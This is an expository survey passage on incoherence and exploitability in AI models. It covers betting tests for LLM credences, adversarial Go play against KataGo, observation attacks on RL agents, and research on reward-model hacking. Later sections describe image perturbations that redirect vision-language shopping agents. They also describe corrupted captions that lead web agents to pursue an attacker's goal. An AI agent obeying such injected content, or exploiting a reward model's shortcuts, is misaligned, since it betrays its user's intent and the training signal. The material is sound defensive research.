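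Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, asked small models the same questions in two formats, Russian yes/no and English true/false. For Qwen2.5, the average profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked was 0.151 at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.021 at 3 billion and 0.064 at 7 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but its median exploitable profit on questions about which of two mountains is higher was 0.43, out of a maximum of 0.5. These results come from a follow-up analysis, whereas the measure Dragonevskiy had planned in advance, which looked within single formats, found very little incoherence.

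Ordinary training on text can produce this fault even when it works perfectly. Dragonevskiy proves this with an example in which two writers each produce half the training text. One always asserts a claim and writes formally 80% of the time, while the other always denies it and writes informally 80% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.8 when the question is formal and 0.2 when it is informal. If the model bets at these probabilities, a trader can buy a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true for 0.2, sell the same bet back for 0.8, and make a certain profit of 0.6.

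In the training text, style was good evidence of who was writing. But a user can phrase a question in any style, so its style no longer indicates anything about the claim. Similarly, a faint pattern in an image predicted the label until an attacker began to choose the pattern. Dragonevskiy requires equal prices only for variations that the people deploying the model have declared to mean the same thing, so whether two answers count as inconsistent depends partly on their decision.

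A model's answers can agree with each other and still be false. Dragonevskiy trained the smallest model against a trader that searched for guaranteed profits, and in two of four runs the model became more coherent because its credences stopped tracking the facts. They either all settled at 0.5 or became extreme and mutually consistent but unrelated to the truth. Adding a penalty for inaccurate answers largely solved this. Over ten runs, the profit from comparing formats averaged 0.041, compared with 0.116 for ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy on new facts was about the same at 85%.

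A program's choice can even depend on which of two equivalent formulas it uses. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* studies programs that choose which data to collect next by estimating how much each option would reduce their uncertainty. One formula starts from the uncertainty in the program's current prediction, and the other from the uncertainty in the average of the predictions the program expects to make after seeing the data. Both then subtract the uncertainty the program expects to have left.

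For a coherent program, the current uncertainty equals the uncertainty of the average future prediction, so the two formulas have the same starting point. For an incoherent one, suppose the current uncertainty is 1.00, and the expected remaining uncertainty is 0.50 after option A and 0.48 after option B. B then scores higher under the first formula, by 0.52 to 0.50. If the average future prediction has an uncertainty of 1.05 for A and 1.00 for B, A scores higher under the second formula, by 0.55 to 0.52. The goal is the same under both formulas, so the disagreement comes from the program's predictions. Such disagreements occurred with every approximate model in the study, and how much harm they did depended mainly on the model's accuracy.

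### Three tests for consistent choices

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes three tests that don't require knowing the right answers. For each test, a theorem establishes that a set of answers passes if and only if some credences, some utility function, or both could explain it. The first is the betting test that Andrews later ran with Sarkar.

The second test uses purchases at different prices. Suppose a system has 10 to spend. When apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, it buys 4 apples and 2 pears, although 2 apples and 4 pears would have cost only 8. When the prices are reversed, it buys 2 apples and 4 pears, although the first basket would now have cost only 8. The two choices imply opposite preferences between the same baskets, which no ordinary utility function can explain. A standard index measures how far the budgets must shrink before such contradictions disappear. It is 1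 for consistent choices and 0.8 here.

The third test checks credences and utilities together. Suppose a system can buy claims that pay 1 if it rains and claims that pay 1 if it is sunny. When rain claims cost 2 and sun claims cost 1, it buys 8 rain claims and 7 sun claims. Later, with the prices reversed and only 10 to spend, it buys 2 rain claims and 4 sun claims.

This passes the second test, because the system could not have afforded its first portfolio the second time. But if the system never seeks risk for its own sake, no single credence in rain can explain both purchases. The first makes sense only if it thinks rain is at least twice as likely as sun, and the second only if it thinks rain is at most half as likely as sun.

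A failure like this doesn't show whether beliefs or preferences are at fault. The system might value money differently on rainy and sunny days, which could explain both purchases. Andrews points to a version of the test that allows for this.

Andrews also recommends giving a model each problem in several wordings and counting any disagreement between its answers as a violation, which makes Ramsey's complaint part of the tests.

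*Revealed Rationality* reviews other people's experiments but contains none of its own. In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgeting tasks, and it averaged above 0.997 on the index, higher than people in comparable experiments. The tasks involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, so the model's choices had limited opportunity to conflict. Wen found in 2025 that giving a model an expert persona made its choices substantially less consistent. Andrews found no results from the third test for language models. The closest evidence is a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues, in which models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their decisions.

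The buyer of spare parts could pass all three tests and still pay for a fake. It could price every bet and divide every budget to fit its credence of 0.95 that the part is genuine. The tests check only whether its answers fit together, not whether the part is genuine. Andrews stresses that a system that passes has some credences and some utility function, but both could be terrible.

An evaluator could treat the altered photograph as a paraphrase of the original, and the buyer would then fail the consistency check because it gave the two different verdicts. But the evaluator would first have to decide that the photographs are equivalent. A buyer that accepted every part as genuine would still pass the check.

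### Are next-word predictors bound to be exploitable?

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that language models can't be fully coherent, however large they become, because they work by predicting the next word. Suppose someone asks a model in three separate conversations how likely A is, how likely B is, and how likely it is that one or the other happens. A and B can't both happen. The model is unsure which set of answers is right:

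| Probability the model gives this set | A | B | A or B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each row is coherent. But a model that always gives the most probable answer will say 30% for A, 40% for B and only 30% for "A or B", because the last two rows agree on 30% for "A or B" and together outweigh the first. If each winning bet pays 100, the model will buy A for 30, buy B for 40 and sell "A or B" for 30, so it loses 40 whatever happens. A person who was unsure between the rows could average them and answer 21%, 25% and 46%, which add up correctly.

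Goldstein makes a similar argument about preferences. Suppose a model gives probability 0.4 to the ranking ABC and 0.2 each to BCA, CAB and CBA. Asked about two options at a time, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 0.6. Majority votes can form the same kind of cycle. If these outputs count as preferences, the cycle is a real money pump, and correcting a belief about the world wouldn't stop it.

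The weakest step is the assumption that the model spreads its probability over several answers. Uncertainty about whether A will happen doesn't imply uncertainty about which number to write, since a model could average the rows internally and then write "21%" with near certainty. Goldstein replies that training favours spread-out predictions because people's writing about likelihood varies as much as their writing about anything else. That is plausible for a model trained only to imitate text, but developers then train models to give good answers. Goldstein dismisses this later stage as irrelevant without showing that predictions remain spread out after it.

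Some evidence suggests that it doesn't always survive. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each of their basic questions five times, and it gave the same answer all five times to 95% of them. If a model drew its answers about A from the probabilities in the table, all five would match only about 1.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B was still slightly incoherent, so settling on one answer doesn't guarantee coherence. But Goldstein's mechanism can't explain much of the remaining incoherence.

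Goldstein accepts that the argument doesn't apply within a single conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers and make later ones fit. Consistent with this, Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell almost to zero when they asked all fourteen questions about a stock in one query.

Researchers also disagree about which numbers count as a model's beliefs. Hofweber, Hase, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2024) use the model's internal probabilities of answering yes or no. A model's probability of answering yes could be 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B", which is coherent, and the model could still answer no, no and yes. Goldstein objects that these probabilities don't work like beliefs, because the model doesn't combine them with desires to choose an answer.

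The evidence on preferences so far gives Goldstein's argument little support. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that cycles were rare with separate menus, which is the setting where they should appear.

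## Adjusting the test for agents that act over time

A Go program's move changes the board and the opponent's reply, whereas an image classifier's answer has no effect on the next picture it receives. During training, the move also changes which positions the program learns from. The informed-attacker and belief-correction tests still work on agents like the Go program, but need some adjustment.

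### Errors about what will follow

In the ring attack, nobody tampers with KataGo's input. KataGo is wrong about what will happen to the ring, so the belief to correct is a prediction.

In a 2022 experiment that Wang and colleagues discuss, Lan and others added two moves to a Go game record, which is the closest thing in Go to altering a photograph. KataGo then played badly when it searched fewer than 50 positions, although with 800 visits it judged that the extra moves hardly affected who was winning. Wang and colleagues object that the altered record was unrealistic because it implied that KataGo had just chosen a poor move. Also, an attacker who could choose the opponent's moves could simply make it resign.

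Go also lacks a natural perturbation set. People can agree that a tiny change to each pixel of a photograph does not change its label, but a single legal move in Go can turn a won game into a lost one. Tseng and colleagues therefore measure robustness by whether anyone can lure the program into a losing blunder that a human would not make, how much computing power it takes to train a winning adversary, and how efficiently extra search removes the weakness.

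The condition for misperception, that a better credence was available from the same evidence, needs a similar change. In Go, a perfect reasoner could always have reached a better credence, so the condition doesn't rule out any mistakes.

Comparing KataGo with weaker players is more useful. Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call it an attack if someone just trained a better Go player. They looked for an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to players KataGo beats. If a novice can see that a ring of stones is in danger, KataGo could have made a better estimate.

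### One number for the forecast and the reward

The belief-correction test requires a belief that an engineer can change on its own. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual division. A reward function specifies what the agent should want, and a transition model describes how the world responds to its actions. But many agents learn a single value for each action $a$ in each state $s$, which combines the two:

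$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

If the only rewards are 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and there is no discounting, the value of a position is the probability of winning. KataGo's estimate can be read roughly this way. But if a draw has a reward of 0.5, the value no longer determines the probability of winning, since 0.5 could mean a certain draw or an even chance of winning or losing. With a discount factor of 0.99 per move, it could also mean a certain win 69 moves away.

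Suppose an agent has to deliver medicine to a village. A delivery over the mountain pass earns 10, but the pass is open only 40% of the time and a failed trip earns nothing. The valley road always earns 6. The correct values are therefore 4 for the pass and 6 for the road. The agent's network gives the pass a value of 8, so the agent tries the pass and usually fails.

| Possible explanation | Chance that the pass is open | Worth of a delivery over the pass | Value of the pass |
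| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong forecast | 0.8 | 10 | 8 |
| Different reward | 0.4 | 20 | 8 |

If the reward explains the error, the agent knows the odds and has consistent preferences, but it values mountain deliveries more than its designer intended.

Changing the 8 to a 4 would send the agent down the valley road under either explanation, so it doesn't test whether correcting a belief fixes the behavior. For that, an engineer has to change the forecast and leave the reward alone, which she can do if the agent has a separate world model. If it doesn't, she can look at the agent's value in a state where the outcome is certain. Once the agent is through the pass and certain to deliver, its value should be about 10 if the forecast was wrong and about 20 if the reward is different.

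This check assumes that the network's values are consistent with each other. A network could give the pass a value of 8 from the bottom of the mountain, but values that average 4 once the agent has found out whether the pass is open. This mismatch is called Bellman error, and training is designed to reduce it. When the error is large, the engineer can't safely infer either a forecast or a reward from the values.

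### A player with no false belief about the game

An agent can also be exploitable while it understands the game completely. Take an agent that plays rock-paper-scissors for 1 point a win and −1 a loss, and expects its opponent to choose each throw a third of the time. Rock then has an expected value of

$$\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times 0 + \tfrac13 \times (-1) = 0,$$

and so do paper and scissors. The agent is indifferent, and its program breaks ties by choosing whatever comes first on the list, which is rock. An opponent who notices this plays paper and takes a point every round.

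Both tests point to a false belief. The opponent had to know what the agent would throw, which counts as an advantage under Mahtani's rule for bookies. And an agent that correctly expected paper would have played scissors and won. But this correction helps only against the current opponent. Once the agent always plays scissors, the next opponent plays rock and again takes a point every round.

Mixing the throws does solve the problem:

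| How the agent plays | Opponent's best reply | Agent's exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter each | Paper | 0.25 |
| Each throw a third of the time | Any throw | 0 |

The agent's preferences are the same in every row. Its belief about the opponent can also stay the same, because an agent that thinks all three throws are equally good expects to lose nothing by choosing among them at random.

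The expected utility formula left this out because it assumes that the act does not affect the state. An opponent who studies the agent responds to its way of playing. If we compare ways of playing instead of single throws, every predictable throw is worth −1 against such an opponent, and the even mix is worth 0.

Before attributing an agent's losses to false beliefs about the game, we should ask whether a best-responding opponent would still gain if the agent were right about the rules, the payoffs and the position. In rock-paper-scissors the opponent would still gain, so the fault lies in how the agent chooses its moves.

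### When an attacker edits every observation

Huang and colleagues altered the screen of an Atari agent frame after frame. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give a formal model of this, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state $s$. The attacker shows the agent a state $\hat s$ from an allowed set $B(s)$, and the agent chooses its action as if $\hat s$ were true, but the world moves on from $s$. If $\pi(a \mid \hat s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ when it sees $\hat s$, its value under the worst attack satisfies

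$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

The attacker counts future losses as well as immediate ones. It may therefore pass up a small error now to cause one with a larger loss later, a choice that doesn't arise when the attack is on a single photograph.

In an ordinary decision process, some policy without memory or randomness is best from every state. This may not hold when an attacker can alter the agent's observations. A small example from Zhang and colleagues can be described as three rooms in a circle, where the agent can stay or move on to the next room and the attacker can make any room look like any other. The agent earns 1 for moving on from room 1 and 1 for staying in room 2 or room 3. With a discount factor of 0.99, earning 1 at every step is worth 100.

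| Policy under the worst attack | Start in room 1 | Start in room 2 | Start in room 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move on from room 1, stay in rooms 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy in the top row would earn 100 from every room without an attack. Under attack, it earns nothing because the attacker shows it the wrong room each time. The coin-tosser behaves the same way whatever it sees, so the attacker can't influence it. No deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin from every room. A weighted coin does even better. An agent that stays with probability 0.9 earns about 61, 66 and 63.

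No memoryless policy is best from all three rooms, even if it can randomise. To earn the full 100 from room 2, the agent must stay regardless of what it sees, and then it earns nothing from room 1.

Two kinds of behaviour that look like faults can therefore be sensible under attack. An agent that acts differently on the same observation may be randomising to protect itself, which doesn't show that its preferences are inconsistent. An agent that always stays, and loses after starting in room 1, may have made a good bet on where it would start. Its loss can't be called a misperception without first specifying how likely each starting room was.

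### What memory adds

If the agent knows that it starts in room 1 and can remember its own moves, it can earn the full 100 by ignoring what it sees, moving on once and then staying forever. But Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, use the same example and prove that even with memory there is not always a policy that is best from every start. This is because the agent must move on at once if it starts in room 1 and stay if it starts in room 2, but the attacker can make the two starts look identical. A best policy against the worst attack does exist once the probabilities of the starting states are fixed.

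Memory can help an agent withstand false observations even when its values contain no error. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that has to reach a target and avoid traps in a small grid world. The agent stores the exact value of every square in a table, so no neural network is involved. An attacker who can misreport the agent's position by one square still makes it walk into a trap repeatedly. Against that same fixed attacker, a policy with eight memory states earned almost the full reward.

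The agent in the grid has a false belief about where it is. Without memory it can't discover this, because each report looks normal. An agent that remembers its last square and step can notice that the next report doesn't fit. So whether the agent could have formed a better credence from the same evidence depends on how much of the past counts as its evidence.

Memory doesn't help unless training teaches the agent to use it. In the 2021 experiments, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah averaged 7,117 points without an attack and −660 under the strongest attack, because the attacker made it run backwards. A version with memory and ordinary training did no better, scoring −886. When Zhang and colleagues trained the agent with memory against an attacker that kept learning, and also penalised abrupt changes in its actions, it scored 4,806 under attack.

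Attackers can use memory as well. Kaplowitz and colleagues solved a 12-step version of the Atari game Freeway with two starting screens that the attacker could make hard to tell apart. The attack lowered the agent's value from 0.857 to 0.759 when neither side had memory, and to 0.817 when both did. But in a smaller game they constructed, giving both sides memory lowered the agent's value from 0.25 to 0.

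### When the best action survives the attack

In the rooms example the attacker destroys all the information in the observation. Most attacks on Atari screens are much milder, and a person could still see where the ball is. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if no allowed change alters which action is best, the best policy for ordinary conditions is also the best under attack. That policy would choose the same action for the altered state as for the true one, so the attack would have no effect. A follow-up, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), builds this condition into the decision process.

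Trained agents fail anyway because their learned value estimates contain errors. Ordinary training mainly reduces the average error. Li and colleagues construct a case in which the average error is arbitrarily small and the agent chooses badly in only a tiny share of states, yet almost every state has a neighbour that would mislead the agent. Limiting the largest error prevents this. Classifiers show the same gap when their standard accuracy is high but their robust accuracy is low.

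Results for Pong fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 1/255, which made an ordinary agent lose by 21 points instead of winning by 21, the maximum. They also trained an agent with a penalty for changing its preferred action between neighbouring states, much as TRADES does for classifiers. This agent won by 21 with or without the attack. In Freeway, the same method raised the score under attack from 0 to 30 but lowered the score without an attack from 34 to 30.

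An engineer should therefore check whether the attack changes the best action. If the best action stays the same, the agent misjudged a state that it had enough information to judge correctly. If the best action changes, as in the rooms, part of the loss may be unavoidable, and the engineer should compare the agent with the best policy that faces the same attack.

Li and colleagues argue that in complicated tasks very few states break their condition. That is probably right for tiny changes, but an attacker who acts over many steps may be able to steer the agent into those few states.

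### Thinking again before acting

A plain classifier answers after one pass through its network, but KataGo can search for longer. Longer search corrected its last losing move in eight of ten lost games. Some attacks succeed almost entirely because KataGo searches too little. Tseng and colleagues trained adversaries against a version of KataGo that had nine rounds of defensive training. One of them won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096.

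An error of this kind is still a false belief, but the agent could have corrected it with what it already had. An engineer would therefore ask why it stopped searching. KataGo stops when it reaches the number of visits set by the person running it. Someone who wants a move within a second accepts more mistakes than someone who can wait an hour, so the tradeoff between speed and accuracy reflects that person's preference.

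An agent that decides for itself when to stop checking can stop too early, because the more confident it is in a mistake, the less it expects to gain from checking. Suppose again that defending the ring is worth 1, while playing elsewhere is worth 1.01 if the ring is safe and 0 if it isn't. An agent with a credence of 0.995 that the ring is safe expects to gain only 0.005 from finding out for certain. If the real chance that it's safe is 0.05, finding out is worth about 0.95.

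A second look helps less when the attacker controls what the agent sees, because it can be as misleading as the first. KataGo's search avoids this problem because it computes future positions from the rules of Go, although the network still has to evaluate most of them.

### Strength and robustness in Go

Tsipras and colleagues proved that their classification task has a trade-off between ordinary and robust performance. The trade-off depends on altered and unaltered inputs that look the same but need different answers. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and has no such fundamental trade-off.

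The 6.5 points White receives rule out a draw, so in every position one of the players can force a win. When a perfect player has a forced win, it beats everyone, even an opponent with a complete copy of its program. In a losing position it can try any trap, because it has no forced win to give up. It therefore never has to choose between playing well against ordinary opponents and being safe against attackers.

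Rock-paper-scissors does force that choice, because the players move at the same time. The even mix guarantees an average of 0, but it earns only 0 against someone who always throws rock, when paper would earn 1. A player who switches to paper to take advantage of this can then lose to an opponent who switches to scissors.

This strengthens the diagnosis of KataGo. Being predictable would not hurt a Go program that valued every position correctly and always chose a winning move. KataGo lost games it could still have won, so the fault must lie in its estimates or in how it turns them into moves. Its misplaced confidence suggests that the estimates are at fault. KataGo also cannot have been merely unlucky, as Betty was with her coin, because Go has no chance events or hidden information.

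Learning better estimates takes a lot of computing power, however. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computing power to train attackers as to train defenders. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat. When computing power is limited, training games used for defence leave fewer for everything else. Any resulting loss of strength comes from the limits on training, and doesn't show that the best Go player would have to be fragile.

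### Learning from its own games

A classifier's training photographs stay the same whatever it learns, but KataGo learns from games against itself, so its current estimates affect the games it later trains on. If both copies estimate that a ring of stones is safe, neither has a reason to attack it, and few games will provide evidence against that estimate.

In theory, self-play can remove every weakness. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of it provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its play. But the result depends on how each new version is trained, even in rock-paper-scissors. If each version learns to beat only the latest one, the versions cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back, and each has an exploitability of 1. If each version instead learns to beat the average of all the earlier ones, that average gradually approaches playing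 each throw a third of the time. The average then becomes unexploitable, but any single version may still be predictable.

KataGo's estimate may also apply only to self-play, because its network learns to predict who wins games between copies of itself. Suppose a ring is in serious danger in 1,000 such games, and the attacking copy finds the capture in only 10 of them. The ring survives the other 990, so a credence of 0.99 in its survival is accurate for those games, but it is far too high against an adversary who knows how to capture rings. On this reading, KataGo is mistaken about its opponent, like the player who always throws rock.

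An engineer could test this by having KataGo play both sides from positions in which the ring is in danger. If the ring survives about as often as KataGo predicts, KataGo forecasts its own games correctly but wrongly assumes that the adversary plays the same way. If KataGo often captures the ring, its forecasts are wrong even for its own games.

KataGo's later training on ring positions succeeded, which suggests that KataGo was wrong about its own play at least some of the time. When copies of KataGo played each other from these positions, they must have captured some of the rings, or KataGo would have learned nothing about the danger.

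Like a classifier's error, KataGo's can be reasonable given its training data, although KataGo's own play helped produce that data. This doesn't make the error a matter of preference, because the training procedure determines how widely the program explores, and KataGo was playing to win throughout. The remedy is more varied experience. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a population of different strategies, which might discover the ring attack without anyone demonstrating it. They also suggest continuing to update the program while an adversary is learning to beat it, so that the adversary can't train against a fixed opponent.

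## Recognising inputs that act on valuation instead of perception

In most of the attacks described so far, the victim was wrong about something, such as what a picture showed or whether a ring of stones was safe. An attack could in principle change what the victim wants without changing its beliefs. For example, an altered photograph might make the parts buyer value a fake part at more than its price, as a film studio might if it needed a prop. The buyer would then pay for a part it was almost sure was fake, and would still buy it if shown proof of the forgery.

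The most likely targets of attacks on valuation are vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. Companies use them to build shopping and booking agents, which often choose between options that are all acceptable, so an attacker may not need to make them misread anything to change their choice. Several recent papers say that their attacks change an agent's "preferences", but they mostly measure how often the agent picks the attacker's option, which doesn't show whether its beliefs stayed the same.

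### Comparing the description with the choice

If a seller has altered the picture of a plastic suitcase, a tester can run the agent once with the original picture and once with the altered one. Each time, she asks the agent to describe the options, checks the description against the facts, and records its choice.

| Description under attack | Choice | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong, e.g. "leather suitcase" | Changed | False belief, if correcting the description restores the choice |
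| Wrong, e.g. "leather suitcase" | Same | Misperception that didn't affect this choice |
| Right | Changed | Possible change in valuation |
| Right | Same | No effect found |

When she corrects a description, she should leave the altered picture on the screen. Removing it would undo its effect, whether on beliefs or on preferences, just as hiding the opponent from the simulated runner removed the trigger without giving the runner accurate information. She should also repeat the test with the options in different orders, because some agents choose largely by position.

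### Attacks on agents that choose from pictures

Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, tested agents that shop through a web browser. Each agent had to choose one of five fashion products that all fitted the request. The attacker could change each pixel value in one product's picture by at most 8/255, which a person would either miss or take for poor image quality. Across four openly available models, this raised how often the agent picked that product from 20.7% to 83.7% of runs. The altered pictures had almost no effect on two small commercial models, Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano.

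In one sample run, the agent correctly named its choice as a pair of grey-framed sunglasses and praised their stylish design and well-known brand. This looks like a correct description with a favourable opinion attached, although the agent's stated reason may not be what caused the choice. Seip and Hein counted choices but not errors of description, so their success rates don't measure how common such cases were.

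Some of these agents may have had no preference for the attack to change. When Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL were not under attack and had to act without writing out their reasoning, they chose almost entirely by a product's position, usually picking the first. Seip and Hein suggest that such models settle for anything that fits the request. If so, the attack could have changed how they broke a tie, as with the rock-paper-scissors player that always picked the first throw on its list, and the new choice would be no worse by the agent's own standards.

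Seip and Hein also tried a booking page with eight listings that showed prices and ratings. The attack raised the target's share of choices from 11.2% to 50.5%. A diverted choice can cost the user money, but they acknowledge that the prices and ratings make it harder to tell why an agent picked a listing.

The altered pictures in the shop also drew more of the models' attention, which measures how strongly each part of the input feeds into the output. The target picture's share rose from 6.4% to 21.2% on average. An agent might therefore pass the description check by describing all five products correctly when asked, yet choose partly in ignorance because it hardly considered four of them.

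Kang, Yeon and Singh (2025) report a 100% success rate against three models in *TRAP*, but they counted an attack as a success if the agent picked the altered picture in more than 25% of trials with four options. They started from deliberately unattractive pictures and moved them towards ideas such as "luxury" and "premium quality". An agent that responds to this probably now believes the item is better than it is. When Seip and Hein tried the method in their own shop, agents chose the target 17.6% of the time, slightly less than without an attack.

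Visible edits also affect choices. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, Pranav M R and colleagues (2026) had nine models choose between pictures of products, houses, hotels and job candidates. Editing a picture without changing the underlying item raised the item's probability of being chosen by roughly 0.2 to 0.4, and further refinement often added another 0.1 to 0.3. People responded similarly. In tests with 154 participants, they chose the original pictures in about 30% of the comparisons that included one, and the refined pictures in 62% to 68%.

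Some image edits gave hotel rooms better furniture or put job candidates in business clothes. Cherep and colleagues accept that preferring some of the results could be rational. Better furniture does make a hotel better, if the picture is accurate. An agent could describe the edited picture perfectly and still be wrong about the hotel, so a tester has to compare the description with the hotel itself.

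The best candidates for a change in preference come from Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Phi*. They showed models a picture that combined a war scene with a peaceful family scene and asked which scene they would want to be part of. Altering the picture raised the share of answers that favoured war from 27% to 67% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 15% to 78% in Llama 3.2. Other questions, such as whether being wealthy would be rewarding, had nothing to do with the picture. LLaVA-1.5's share of wealth-seeking answers still rose from 46% to 89%, which misreading the picture can't easily explain.

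However, the attack sometimes changed perception. One model described a bright, lively city before the attack and piles of rubbish and debris after it. The same method also made LLaVA-1.5 choose fabricated answers more often (70.5% compared with 38.5%).

In one case, a written instruction had almost as much effect as the altered picture. When Lan and colleagues instructed Llama 3.2 to favour war, it did so 73% of the time. The picture may work similarly, by getting the model to answer in a role. If so, its answers wouldn't by themselves show that its preferences are inconsistent.

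### Tracing an attack through the agent's parts

When an agent has separate components, researchers can check which one failed. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this with web agents that are now several generations old. It distinguishes "illusioning", which makes an agent wrong about facts such as an item's colour or price, from "goal misdirection", which gets the agent to do something other than its task, such as leave a comment.

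In one agent, a small model captioned the pictures, and GPT-4o used the captions and the screenshot to choose what to do. After an attack on a single picture, 92% of the captions carried the attacker's message and 31% of runs achieved the attacker's goal, so GPT-4o was misled in about a third of the cases where the captioner failed.

An agent that obeys an instruction in a corrupted caption may still want to serve its user. It has mistaken the seller's words for a description of the product or for something its user wants, which is a false belief about where the message came from.

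Some agents also had an evaluator, which decides whether a finished attempt has met the user's goal. Others had a value function, which scores possible next actions. Attacking either of these alone achieved the attacker's goal in 8% of runs. Wu and colleagues attacked the evaluator by giving it a corrupted caption while the model that chose the actions received a clean one. The attack targeted a component that assigns value, but it worked by giving that component false information, which led it to misjudge whether the agent had met the user's goal. Scores can also be wrong because a forecast is wrong, as with the value estimates of agents that act over time.

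An evaluator with clean captions reduced the attacker's success rate from 31% to 25%, but one with corrupted captions raised it to 36%. Similarly, the attacker succeeded 26% of the time with a clean value function and 38% of the time with a corrupted one.

The researchers also ran something close to the belief-correction test. They had GPT-4o caption each picture separately and replace any caption that disagreed with its own. The attack on the captioner then almost never succeeded, even though the user's goal was the same, so false descriptions had caused nearly all of these failures. The repair isn't fully secure, since a different attack corrupted 38% of the captions that GPT-4o wrote itself.

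### When the description is right and the choice still changes

Suppose an agent is choosing between a black suitcase and a grey one at the same price. It values a durable case at 100 and a flimsy one at 20. It believes the black case is durable with probability 0.3, so it values that case at 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44. For the grey case the probability is 0.5, which gives a value of 60, so the agent picks grey. A seller then alters the picture of the black case, and the agent picks black. Both before and after the change, the agent correctly describes the black case as black plastic with four wheels.

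The altered picture may have raised the agent's credence in durability to 0.8, which would make the black case worth 84. Nobody asked about durability, so the false belief stayed hidden. If the tester tells the agent that only three in ten of these cases are durable, it goes back to choosing the grey case, even with the altered picture still on screen.

Alternatively, the picture may have given the agent a new preference. Its credence that the case is durable is still 0.3, but it now adds 30 to the value of anything black, so it values the case at 74. Telling it that three in ten are durable makes no difference, because it already believed that. Its preferences may still be consistent, since a single utility function can include a bonus for black. The user who sent it shopping has good reason to complain, because the agent no longer wants what the user wants.

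If the bonus for black applies only while the altered picture is showing, the agent's choices can form a cycle. It prefers black to grey when it sees the altered picture and grey to black when it sees the original. A trader can switch the pictures and charge 1 for each swap, so each round leaves the agent with the same suitcase and 2 less money. If the agent knows that both pictures show the same case, knows which offers are coming, and still pays, the trader needs no information that the agent lacks. This is the only one of the three possibilities that is a money pump. To exploit the hidden false belief, a trader has to know more about the suitcase than the agent does, and a lasting bonus for black gives the trader no way to sell the agent back what it started with.

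None of these attack studies reports cycles of this kind. There is more evidence on cycles in language models' ordinary choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found that more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 on one set of comparisons. Models that strongly favoured options in a particular position were more likely to have cycles. On another set, the correlation was −0.25 after the researchers excluded those models, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

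*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that some apparent cycles come from pooling answers. A model may use several rankings, each consistent, and answer from different ones at different times. This resembles Goldstein's example, in which majority votes over consistent rankings form a cycle. A trader who dealt with such a model in separate conversations might profit on average, but in any given round he wouldn't have the guaranteed profit that a money pump requires.

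*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* distinguishes having coherent preferences over economic content from ignoring irrelevant details of presentation. A model could rank gambles consistently but still change its choices when the gambles are labelled differently. So a shopping agent that passes a test for cyclic preferences with unaltered pictures may still fail it when someone alters the pictures.

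### Fooled reward models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores answers and has itself learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. In the standard version, the probability that people prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that such a model can't represent cyclic preferences, since it gives each answer a single score. So when a standard reward model gives a terrible answer a high score, the error is a wrong prediction of what people would choose, not a cycle in the model's preferences. Some newer designs compare answers directly and can represent cycles.

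Some of these errors come from relying on patterns that are usually informative. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that people tend to prefer longer answers and that reward models learn this preference, so a padded answer can get a high score. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) contrasts such shortcuts with meaningless text that also scores well. A high score for gibberish looks more like a bug, since people don't generally approve of it.

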